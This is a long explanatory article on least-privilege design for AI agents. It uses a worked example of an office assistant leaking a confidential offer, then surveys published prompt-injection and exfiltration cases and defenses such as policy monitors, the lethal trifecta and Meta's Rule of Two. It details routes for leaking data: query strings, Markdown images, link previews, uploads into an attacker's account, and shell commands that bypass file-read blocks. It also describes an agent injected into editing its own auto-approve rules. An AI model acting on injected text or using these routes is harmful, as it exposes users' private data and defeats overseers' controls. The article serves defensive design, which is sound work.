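# Least-privilege design for AI agents that can read private data and contact the outside network

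## What is an agent allowed to do, and what does least privilege mean for it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until it has finished a task. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, files and internal databases, and to tools that reach the open internet. This access makes agents useful, but an agent that can read private data and contact outsiders can also leak that data, either by mistake or because someone has tricked it. Least-privilege design limits the damage by giving the agent only the access its task requires and enforcing that limit with ordinary program code. The principle is about fifty years old, but most of the work on applying it to language-model agents is very recent, and much of it explains why the old methods do not transfer directly.

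### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program builds a text prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either an answer to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. The call contains the tool's name and its arguments, the values the function needs. Codex's shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The program runs the function, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

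Each new query includes the earlier messages, tool calls and results. When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve what has happened so far. A session is one run of an agent with a continuous context like this. This continuity matters for security because whatever the agent read in its second step can still influence its fortieth step.

In a hypothetical example, an office worker named Ana has an assistant with three tools, which read her mailbox, fetch web addresses and send email. Her mailbox holds a confidential offer of £48,200. She asks the assistant to compare it with three suppliers' public price pages and email a summary to her colleague Ben, who is entitled to see the figure. The model searches the mailbox, which brings the offer into its context, and then fetches the three pages. One page contains text, hidden from human visitors, that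 instructs any AI assistant to pass on what it knows about competing offers. By the time the model writes to Ben, its context contains Ana's request, the offer, three price lists and a stranger's instructions, all in one sequence.

### Instructions and data in one stream

All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers add role tags to show whether a passage comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some roles more weight than others. But the tags are only more tokens in the same sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C contrasts this with databases, where developers can use a form of query that makes it impossible for the engine to execute a user's input as a command. A language model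 only predicts the next token, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as developers fixed SQL injection.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well tags determine which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise that role from the model's internal activations. The training texts were identical except for the tags around them, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then gave a model a conversation in which every line carried the user tag, including passages the model had written as its own reasoning. The probes still classified those passages as the model's reasoning, with an average probability of 85 per cent, exactly as under the correct tags, so the style of the text had outweighed its label. Ana's problem is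 the related case of text that sounds like a user but arrives as tool output. In one of the models, the probes rated such text 87.6 per cent user and 9.3 per cent tool.

This confusion predicts leaks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, Ye and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes measured least confusion to 70 per cent where they measured most. When an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a malicious web page, plain injected commands worked in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on every model but one, where they worked in 26 per cent. Adding text that imitated the models' own reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent. These were OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Still, a designer can infer little about attacks with unfamiliar wording from a low success rate for familiar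 ones.

This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Somebody places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Content is untrusted if someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered it, which covers nearly all of the web and most of any mailbox. An agent is compromised once an attacker chooses some or all of its next actions. In Ana's case, the attacker's aim is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. Private data includes the offer, along with any chat history, stored memories, files and passwords the agent can read.

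Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* against training models never to follow instructions in retrieved content, because agents often need to follow them. An agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and an agent asked to summarise one bug report may rightly read another that the first depends on. One of Ana's suppliers might write that prices for large orders are on a separate page, and Ana would want the assistant to look there. They also point out that a model which acts on data must let the data shape its output. Even a model that obeyed no embedded command could copy a poisoned value, such as a false address for Ben, into a tool call's arguments.

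### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. As one of eight rules for designing protection mechanisms, they wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko's 2017 slides for a university security course, *Principles*, reproduce the original page. Two of the paper's other rules matter for agents: the system should refuse access unless something explicitly permits it (fail-safe defaults), and it should check every access to every object (complete mediation). Ana wants what the paper's glossary calls confinement, which means that a borrowed program may use the data but cannot release it.

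Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about what can go wrong without least privilege. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler, the program that translates source code. The company let the compiler write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

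Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and its lack of any way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He also observes that the code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the company added the extra permission.

Ana's assistant is a deputy of this kind. It has her authority over her mailbox and outgoing mail, and it reads text from both her and three suppliers. If it acts on the hidden text, whoever wrote that text gets to use Ana's access to a mailbox they could never have opened themselves. The mail server won't prevent this, because the request arrives with Ana's valid credentials. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace a similar path through an assistant that summarises invoices from an inbox, where the service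 at the end can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that text in a message caused the call.

Ana is worse off than Tymshare in one respect, because Hardy had a fix for Tymshare's problem. The fix was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to write there. David C argues that classical confused deputies can be fixed in this way, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but cannot rule it out. The reason to concentrate on impact is that, according to Surapani and colleagues, the harm an injection does depends on the authority available at that moment and hardly at all on how sophisticated the injected text is.

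### Five levels of access

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish what an agent can invoke from what it has authority to do. Many agents now in use are built without this distinction. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. In a GitHub example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a user who connects an agent with a classic access token, at its broad "repo" setting, gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every project the user can reach.

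Surapani and colleagues name five levels at which a designer can narrow what an agent is allowed to do. The last concerns sub-agents, other agents that take over part of the work.

| Level | What the designer limits | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | Mailbox, web and email, but no calendar or payments |
| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | No email before the comparison exists |
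| Argument | The recipient, address, file or amount in the call | Email to Ben only; fetches from the three price pages only |
| Data | How much of a result reaches the model | The message with the offer, without the rest of the mailbox |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | A helper that reads price pages cannot open the mailbox |

Limiting the tool inventory does not protect Ana here. Certain kinds of access are dangerous mainly in combination, and her task needs all three of the tools that the attack needs, so removing every other tool does not help. Checking each invocation helps a little, but the task ends with an email, so sending one is legitimate at some point. Ana and the stranger want different arguments for that call, since she wants the email to go to Ben and the stranger wants it to go elsewhere. Limits on data cannot withhold the offer, because the comparison requires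 it, but they can keep thousands of other messages out of the session.

Many existing permissions specify which tools an agent may use but not which arguments it may pass to them. Surapani and colleagues note that a typical access token may grant the right to send email without recording the permitted recipient or the task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains. By an oversight, it let `ping`, an ordinary network test, run without approval and with any argument. An attacker could inject instructions that made the agent send out secret keys through that argument.

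### Why this is harder than for a fixed program

People can work out in advance which permissions an ordinary program needs. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app's developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and can show the user its permissions at installation. An analyst can then read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent gets its task from a sentence its user writes, so it has no developer who fixed the task in advance and no code for that task that an analyst could check.

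Their example is a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and blocks everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose its permission to write. Wiping the session and writing a new policy is secure, but it discards what the agent has learned. Basing the new policy on the existing session means relying on text that strangers may have helped to write.

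Zhou and Zhang place the difficulty even earlier, in the choice of a plan. If G is the set of permissions the user has granted and A(π) is the set that a plan π requires, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that it needs nothing outside the grant. Trimming permissions after the agent has chosen a plan cannot achieve this. If Ana's assistant decides to upload the offer to an online spreadsheet service, that plan strictly needs the upload permission. A designer who grants only what the plan needs will therefore grant it, even though the assistant could have compared the four prices locally without uploading anything.

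Agents do not reliably choose the less privileged option. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of cases. Ana also never stated a G, so someone has to turn the one sentence she typed into rules.

### The policy monitor and the attacker

Writing rules into the prompt does not enforce them, wherever the rules come from. Surapani and colleagues accept that training a model to respect its instructions reduces the number of unauthorised actions it proposes. They want to keep that layer, but not rely on it for the final decision about whether an action is allowed. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a check that correctly refuses access 99 per cent of the time leaves an attacker the remaining 1 per cent to exploit.

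A policy monitor is ordinary program code that intercepts each tool call the model requests and allows, changes or blocks it by fixed rules before it runs, so the model does not decide which calls go through. If the model proposes an email to an unfamiliar address, the monitor blocks it because the recipient is not on the allowed list, which contains only Ben. This check doesn't depend on why the model proposed the message.

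Any such design depends on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. Here the attacker writes some of what the agent reads, such as a web page or an incoming email. The attacker also sees some of what the agent sends, including messages to the attacker's own address and data carried less obviously in ordinary web requests. The attacker does not control the policy monitor, Ana is honest, and nobody has tampered with the model's weights or the hardware. The designer assumes that once the model has read untrusted content, it may propose any call its tools permit.

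Keeping the monitor out of the attacker's reach takes work. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could rewrite its own rules by modifying its settings file. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which injected text led the agent to add malicious commands to the list of those it could run automatically.

The same leak can happen without an attacker, because agents also make mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder valued least privilege chiefly because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". Ana's assistant might pick the wrong Ben from her address book, or email one of the suppliers to ask for a better price and quote the £48,200 as leverage. A monitor that permits email only to the right Ben stops both messages, whether an injection or a mistake caused them.

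## How does private data leave through an ordinary web request?

An assistant that can fetch web pages can also send out private data. To fetch a page, it must send a request to a server, and whoever writes that request chooses what goes into it, which could include the £48,200 figure from Ana's offer. A careful designer restricts the assistant's email tool first because it could send the figure to a stranger. The risk from the fetch tool is easier to miss because Ana uses it only to read.

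### One leak, step by step

Suppose the policy monitor lets the assistant email only Ben but fetch any web address. After reading the offer, the assistant fetches the third supplier's price page, which contains hidden text in white letters on a white background. The fetch tool returns the page's text without its colours, so the model receives the hidden text along with the prices.

The passage is written as a technical notice. Its author claims that prices depend on any competing offer the customer holds, and that AI assistants should therefore open a second page on the same site, with the amount of that offer added to the end of the address. In published attacks, researchers have used similar pretexts, such as a connectivity check or a staff directory. The model treats the notice as part of its task because Ana wants accurate prices and the notice appears to offer a way to get them.

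The figure is already in the model's context, so the model doesn't have to look for it. If it had not been there, the attacker could have included an instruction to search the mailbox.

The model now writes a tool call with one argument, a web address. An address names a server and the path to a page on it, and often ends in a query, which is text after a question mark. Online shops use the query for search terms and page numbers, and most servers accept almost any text there. The model writes the supplier's server name, the path from the notice and the query `offer=48200`.

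The offer leaves as soon as the tool sends the request. The supplier's server adds a line to its log, normally with the time, the sender's network address and the full path and query. Whoever planted the notice then reads the number in the log. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the request only from eavesdroppers along the way, and the attacker is at the receiving end. The server's reply hardly matters to the leak, but if it contains real prices, the assistant finishes the comparison, emails Ben a correct summary and gives Ana no reason to suspect anything.

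A web fetch can give away anything the sender knows, although designers often class it as a tool that reads rather than writes. The HTTP standard calls such a request "safe", but this means only that it should change nothing on the server. For leaks, the relevant category is the outbound tool, meaning any tool whose use someone outside the user's trusted environment can observe. Ana's fetch and email tools are both outbound.

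The assistant can still leak private text without putting it in an address, because its choice of address also conveys information. Suppose the hostile page has ten links, one for each digit, and each link leads to a page with ten more. If the assistant follows the links for 4, 8, 2, 0 and 0 in turn, it reveals the offer of 48200, although no single address contains that number. Simon Willison's blog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack of this kind from July 2026. Ayush Paul got Anthropic's Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by browsing a site letter by letter, even though Anthropic had barred Claude's fetch tool from opening addresses that the model composed itself.

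### Who makes the request

In Ana's case, the assistant's own tool makes the request. The request can also come from the user's browser or from a company with no part in the task, where controls on the agent's own network connection can't detect it.

| Route | Who makes the request | How an outsider gets the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a page | The agent's tool, often on the provider's servers | Reads the address in a server log |
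| Image in an answer | The user's browser or app, on displaying the answer | Reads the image's address in a server log |
| Link in a chat message | The chat service, to build a preview | Reads the link's address in a server log |
| Web search | The agent's search tool | Reads the query, if the tool passes it to the outsider's server |
| Email | The user's mail service, and later the recipient's mail program if the message contains images | Receives the message, or reads an image's address in a log |
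| Comment or shared document | The agent's tool, signed in as the user | Opens the page where the text now stands |
| File upload | The agent's tool or a program it runs | Collects the file from an account they control |
| Code | The machine that runs the code | Any of the above |

**Fetches and searches.** ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, worked much like Ana's leak, except that the hostile text came by email. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes a demonstration by the security company Radware. Radware sent an email with white-on-white instructions to find the employee's full name and address in the inbox and then open a "public employee lookup" page, which was on a server Radware controlled. The agent acted only when the user asked it for something ordinary, such as a summary of the day's emails.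 It then read the message, which the user had never opened, and made the request.

That request left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer who inspected all the traffic on its own network would have found no trace of it. The researchers called such leaks "nearly impossible to detect" for a business customer. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI had fixed it by early August and marked it resolved on 3 September.

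A search tool can also send private data out, even though searching seems even more like pure reading than fetching does. In September 2025, a day after Notion released version 3.0 of its workspace software with built-in agents, Willison wrote about an attack that Abi Raghuram had found. The hostile text was in a PDF, again in white on white. It led the agent to read a list of clients, join the company names and revenue figures into one string and attach that string to a web address. The agent then gave the address to Notion's search tool, which accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the request delivered the data to the server at that address. As a short-term fix, Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses. The search company would still see whatever the agent typed, but it would be much harder for an outside attacker to get the data.

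**Images.** Many agents write their answers in Markdown, which can embed an image by giving its web address. When the user's browser displays the answer, it requests the image from that address. The answer therefore triggers an outbound request without a tool call, so a policy monitor that intercepts only tool calls has nothing to check.

The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. A single email with hidden instructions could make the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot write internal data into the address of an image, which the user's browser then loaded. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

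On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more attacks on Copilot, under the name ReLeak. Each begins with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while working on a legitimate request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data could leave through an image's address, a link to a saved file, or code. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) adds that on the image route, the browser's request reached the attacker through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying, a year after they exposed a similar flaw, that "too little progress has been made."

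**Email.** An agent could email private data directly to an attacker, but a list of permitted recipients stops that. Willison reported a subtler problem in May 2026 with Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent. Microsoft let the agent email the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because a message to oneself seems to disclose nothing. But those messages could contain images from outside servers. When the user opened one, the mail program requested the images, and their addresses could contain private data. Whole files could leak this way, because OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, can create download links that require no further login. An attacker who found such a link in a log could download the file. Requiring approval for these messages or refusing to load outside images in them would prevent this.

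The same trick would get past Ana's monitor. The monitor permits email to Ben, so it would permit one containing an image with `48200` in its web address. When Ben's mail program loaded the image, it would send the figure to whoever runs the image server.

**Link previews.** When someone posts a link in a chat app, the service usually fetches the page to show a title and thumbnail. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, explains how a compromised agent can leak private data by putting it in a link's address. The chat service requests the link as soon as the message appears, whereas without previews the attacker would have to wait for the user to click. The people who built the preview feature had no reason to expect messages written under a stranger's influence. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, was exposed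 in this way in its default configuration for Telegram. One line in OpenClaw's settings switches previews off, but few users will know they need it.

An attacker doesn't need their own server if the agent can write private data somewhere the attacker can read it. The browser agent from the GitLab example has permission to comment on issue 745. If the project is public, anyone can read private data that the agent puts in a comment, even though the request went to a reputable site with the user's own credentials. A shared spreadsheet or a calendar entry with outside guests could leak data in the same way.

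Files uploaded to a reputable site can also reach an attacker. In January 2026 Willison described an attack by PromptArmor on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The hostile instructions included the attacker's access key for Anthropic's file storage. The agent used that key to upload the user's files, so they went to a permitted address but into the attacker's account.

Code is the broadest route because a program the agent writes can do anything the machine permits, regardless of the limits on the agent's other tools. Willison's November 2025 account of an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding program, shows how an agent can get around limits on reading files. The tools for opening files blocked access to one that contained passwords, so the model used the command line to print its contents. Vendors usually run an agent's code in a sandbox, a closed environment with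 limited access to the outside. One of the ReLeak attacks still got data out through code, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that it did so despite a documented block on outbound traffic.

### How often the leak succeeds, and who notices

The cases above show that such leaks are possible, but not how reliably the attacks work. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) measured how often one small agent leaked under repeated attack. The researchers ran the whole experiment on their own machines. Their agent used qwen2.5:7b, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and automatically fetched any address in the user's message to prepare a preview. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page. The agent's context also contained an invented secret, such as an access key, and the page contained an instruction to send it to a server that the researchers ran. They counted an attack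 as successful if any request reached that server.

The automatic preview adds text to the model's context that the user neither asked for nor sees, including the page's title and its metadata, a description written mainly for search engines. Lan and colleagues placed the instruction in the title, the metadata, the body of the page or the text of a link. They delivered the page either directly or through a chain of redirects, and they told the model to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

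The agent sent data to the attacker's server in 423 of the attack runs, or 88 per cent (the paper's abstract gives the probability as about 0.89). In 120 control runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that server. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks the final answer was innocuous, so a safety check that read only the visible answer would have missed them. Of the 240 runs in which the secret was to be sent whole, 238 succeeded, so neither the position of the instruction nor the redirects made much difference in those runs.

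Splitting the secret made the attack harder to spot but less reliable. Each request contained only four characters, which a filter could easily mistake for routine technical data, and the attacker put the pieces together afterwards. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable secret data fell from 96.7 to 26.3 per cent. Part of that drop occurred because the model had to keep track of the pieces over several tool calls and often failed. In 55 of the 240 runs with splitting, the attacker received nothing, and a run counted as a success even if only one piece arrived. An attacker would have little reason to split Ana's offer, since five digits in an address already look like a product number.

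The 88 per cent figure is a poor guide to the risk in current products. Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker by putting the secret in plain view and giving the model almost no instructions of its own. But they worded the attack bluntly, and a real attacker could improve on it. They suspect that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions more closely, but they tested only one small model. Some newer evidence suggests otherwise. Willison reports that in a test Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in the company's coding agent, with its automatic screening of actions switched on.

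The 95 per cent figure probably carries over better to more capable models. An agent's requests and its final answer are separate outputs, and such a model should find it easier to produce a good summary after leaking data. Finding out whether an agent leaks therefore requires looking at its traffic.

### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

Researchers found all the product flaws described above. Radware saw no sign that anyone had exploited ShadowLeak, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used ReLeak. Most evidence about actual criminals comes instead from searches of the public web.

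Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and two databases of internet-connected machines for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Only 13 of these, on ten sites, were attempts to steal data. Nine targeted the developer's instructions to the model, and four targeted other secrets.

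More than half of the injections were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage. Site owners wrote thousands more as a defense, to keep their text out of training data or to expose automated visitors. These included 598 traps, some of which told an agent to contact an outside server and so reveal itself, which is technically the same technique used against Ana.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how 13 models responded to such texts when summarising a page. Compliance was highest, at up to 8 per cent, among smaller models given the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structural markup. These rates are far below the 88 per cent in *Silent Egress*, but the two experiments measured different things. Lan and colleagues wrote an instruction that told their own agent exactly which request to make, whereas most of the texts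 from the web are crude and aren't aimed at a particular agent.

Google's threat intelligence teams searched the same public archive and reported similar results in April 2026. They found few attempts at data theft, and the example they gave was a site owner's experiment. They saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, apparently from a small base, but Google did not give the absolute numbers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares this scan with one by Forcepoint, a security company. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint's researchers saw the same templates on several domains, which they took as a sign of organised tooling.

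The searches behind these counts look for typical phrases, so they would miss the notice on the supplier's page in Ana's case, which contains none. They also cover only public pages, while the hostile text in ShadowLeak, EchoLeak and ReLeak came by email, which no web crawler can reach. The figures are therefore good evidence that web pages rarely contain crude attempts at theft, but they provide little evidence about targeted attacks on a company's inbox.

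The hostile injections that researchers have found on live sites often had aims other than obtaining private data. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported one meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a July finding by the security company Zscaler that some sites contained hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

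Criminals are preparing for theft as well. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from the summer of 2026, describes tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. They are sold on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. One invitation contained instructions to upload data to a server the attacker controls and then delete those instructions. The victim would not have to accept the invitation, because the calendar program adds it automatically. Proofpoint, which sells email security, still describes these methods as experimental and says that most reporting on them comes from research and speculation. According to Proofpoint, criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people works so well.

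The best-documented recent attempt to extract private data from agents came from a large company, Alibaba Cloud. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in early December a developer was using the company's official command-line tool through an AI agent when his queries began to return errors. Some of the errors contained several thousand characters of English text directing the agent to send back the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and permitted tools.

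The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain, which suggested that the text came from the service and not an impostor. Alibaba confirmed that it had sent the text, called it a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such messages as prompts. The developer's agent sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. But the text came in reply to a routine query to a service that the user had chosen and paid for, and few designers would have thought to treat it as untrusted.

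## Which kinds of access are dangerous together?

The leak needed three things: access to Ana's mailbox, which contained the offer; the ability to fetch web pages, which gave the assistant a way to pass the offer on; and a page that a stranger had written. This combination is usually called the lethal trifecta, after *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025).

### The lethal trifecta

Willison lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send the private data outside. The untrusted content brings in the attacker's instructions, which tell the model to send the private data out through an outbound tool. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft, so the designer doesn't have to estimate how often the model will follow an attacker's instructions.

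In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) says the outbound route is usually the easiest to remove. An email assistant that can't see private mail is useless, and one that can't read outsiders' text misses most of what arrives. It loses less usefulness if it can't contact arbitrary addresses. In June 2025 Willison listed 17 attacks of this kind on named products since April 2023. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the outbound route.

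OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, also limits outbound requests. It doesn't remove injected text, so that text can still distort an answer. Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief as saying that the mode is "not meant for everyone", because it removes some functionality. Outbound access may be the easiest kind to restrict, but restricting it is still difficult because data can leave an agent by many routes.

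### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. An injection that makes an agent delete files or change a supplier's bank details may send no secrets anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers this kind of harm as well. It defines three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
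- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these within a session. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session with a fresh context, the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them.

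Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a database entry or a list of payees. If Ana's assistant could also delete messages, a hostile page could make it destroy the offer without revealing the figure to anyone. The trifecta does not cover that attack, but property C does. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition because he thought some harms his own rule left out were "even nastier" than theft.

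Meta presents the Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege. An assistant can satisfy the rule and still have access to ten years of Ana's mail for a task that needs one message.

A designer can turn such a rule into code. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a filter that checks an agent's permissions for forbidden combinations. In its example company, an agent that can read the database may not also email outsiders or make web requests. If a proposed set of permissions combines database access with either of these, the filter removes the outbound permission. This is stricter than Meta's rule because it forbids the combination whether or not the agent reads untrusted text.

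### Three repairs for Ana's assistant

Ana's assistant has all three properties. Meta analyzes a similar email assistant by removing one property at a time, and we can do the same for Ana's.

| What the designer removes | How | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content (leaves B and C) | It reads mail only from trusted senders and fetches no supplier pages | Compare the public prices, or read mail from anyone new |
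| Private data (leaves A and C) | It cannot open the mailbox | Include the offer in the comparison |
| Free communication (leaves A and B) | It fetches only the three addresses Ana supplied and emails only Ben, in plain text | Follow a supplier's link to bulk prices, or write to a supplier with a question |

Removing untrusted content would stop the agent from doing its task, which is to read the suppliers' untrusted pages. This restriction suits agents that work on a company's own material. Meta's example is an internal coding agent that sees only data whose authors the company has checked.

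Without private data, the assistant can browse the web freely. Ana gets a comparison of three prices and adds the fourth herself. If she types £48,200 into her request to save time, the assistant has private data again. In Meta's version of this design, a web research assistant works without the user's logins. The first request may still contain something private, so the designer tells users how their data might be shared.

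Removing communication fits Ana's task best, but the agent can't give it up entirely because the task starts with web requests and ends with an email. Meta counts property C as removed if the agent can write only to trusted recipients, or if a person checks each draft. For a travel assistant, Meta also limits web requests to addresses from trusted sources, which excludes any the agent has put together itself. Ana provides the three addresses, so a notice on a supplier's page can't add a fourth. The email has to be plain text so that it can't contain an image that leaks data.

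This last repair leaves the hidden text in the context, where it could make the assistant misreport a rival's price to Ben. A supplier who wants the sale might value that misreport more than the £48,200 figure. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the harms its rule does not prevent.

### Changing the order

Ana can keep more of the assistant's abilities if it doesn't need them all at once. Meta allows an agent to move from one pair of properties to another within a session. In its example, an agent starts on the open internet without private data, then makes a one-way switch that lets it reach internal systems but stops it from communicating.

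Ana's session would begin with the mailbox closed. The assistant browses freely and follows the link to the bulk prices. Once the assistant has the prices, the policy monitor turns off the web and email tools and only then opens the mailbox. The assistant reads the offer and shows the comparison on Ana's screen, in a program that loads no outside images. Ana forwards it to Ben herself.

The monitor can't safely turn the web tool back on, because the offer and the stranger's instructions are now in the same context and the assistant could send the figure out at once. Ana needs a new session for her next search. The monitor also has to cancel anything the assistant set up while browsing, such as a scheduled upload. Meta leaves out most of these details and tells designers to make sure an attack can't complete the path from A through B to C.

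In the original version of the task, the assistant used the same tools but opened the mailbox before the web pages, and that order alone made the leak possible.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives an example of a rule that interrupts the path earlier. If the agent's most recent input is untrusted, the agent may not read confidential data until the user confirms. The assistant would then have to ask Ana before going from a price page to her mailbox. The rule would not have helped in the original order, when the offer was already in the context. Because it checks only the most recent input, it also stops applying once a trusted input arrives, even though the hostile text is still in the context.

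### One connector with all three

Designers can apply these rules only if they know which properties an agent has, and a list of its tools can mislead them. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, runs an official one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that this single server supplied everything needed to steal data.

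Researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner created a test user with several private projects and a public one, a simple Pac-Man game. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub project. The researchers filed one on the game, writing that its author deserved more recognition and asking the reader to look through all the author's projects and add the findings to the game's public description. Next, the test user asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues.

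The agent read the private projects and wrote about them in a pull request (a proposed change) on a public project, where anyone could see it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The desktop program asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

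Every tool worked as intended, and the researchers concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server. The same few tools have different properties depending on which project the agent uses them on. Reading an issue on the public project brings in untrusted content, reading a private project brings in private data, and writing to the public project publishes whatever the agent writes. A designer therefore has to assign the properties to each tool call, including its arguments, rather than to the connector as a whole.

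Invariant Labs proposed a rule that blocks any call naming a different project from the one named earlier in the session. An agent working on a public project then has no private data to leak. If the agent is working on a private project, whatever it writes there stays out of public view. The drawback is that an agent can't, for instance, fix a bug in a public library by looking at the private program that triggers it.

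In August 2025, GitHub began checking tool calls that involve public projects for secrets such as access keys (GitHub, 2025). This blocks a common way to steal credentials, but it doesn't catch private information such as a salary or a plan to emigrate.

### Harmless apart, dangerous together

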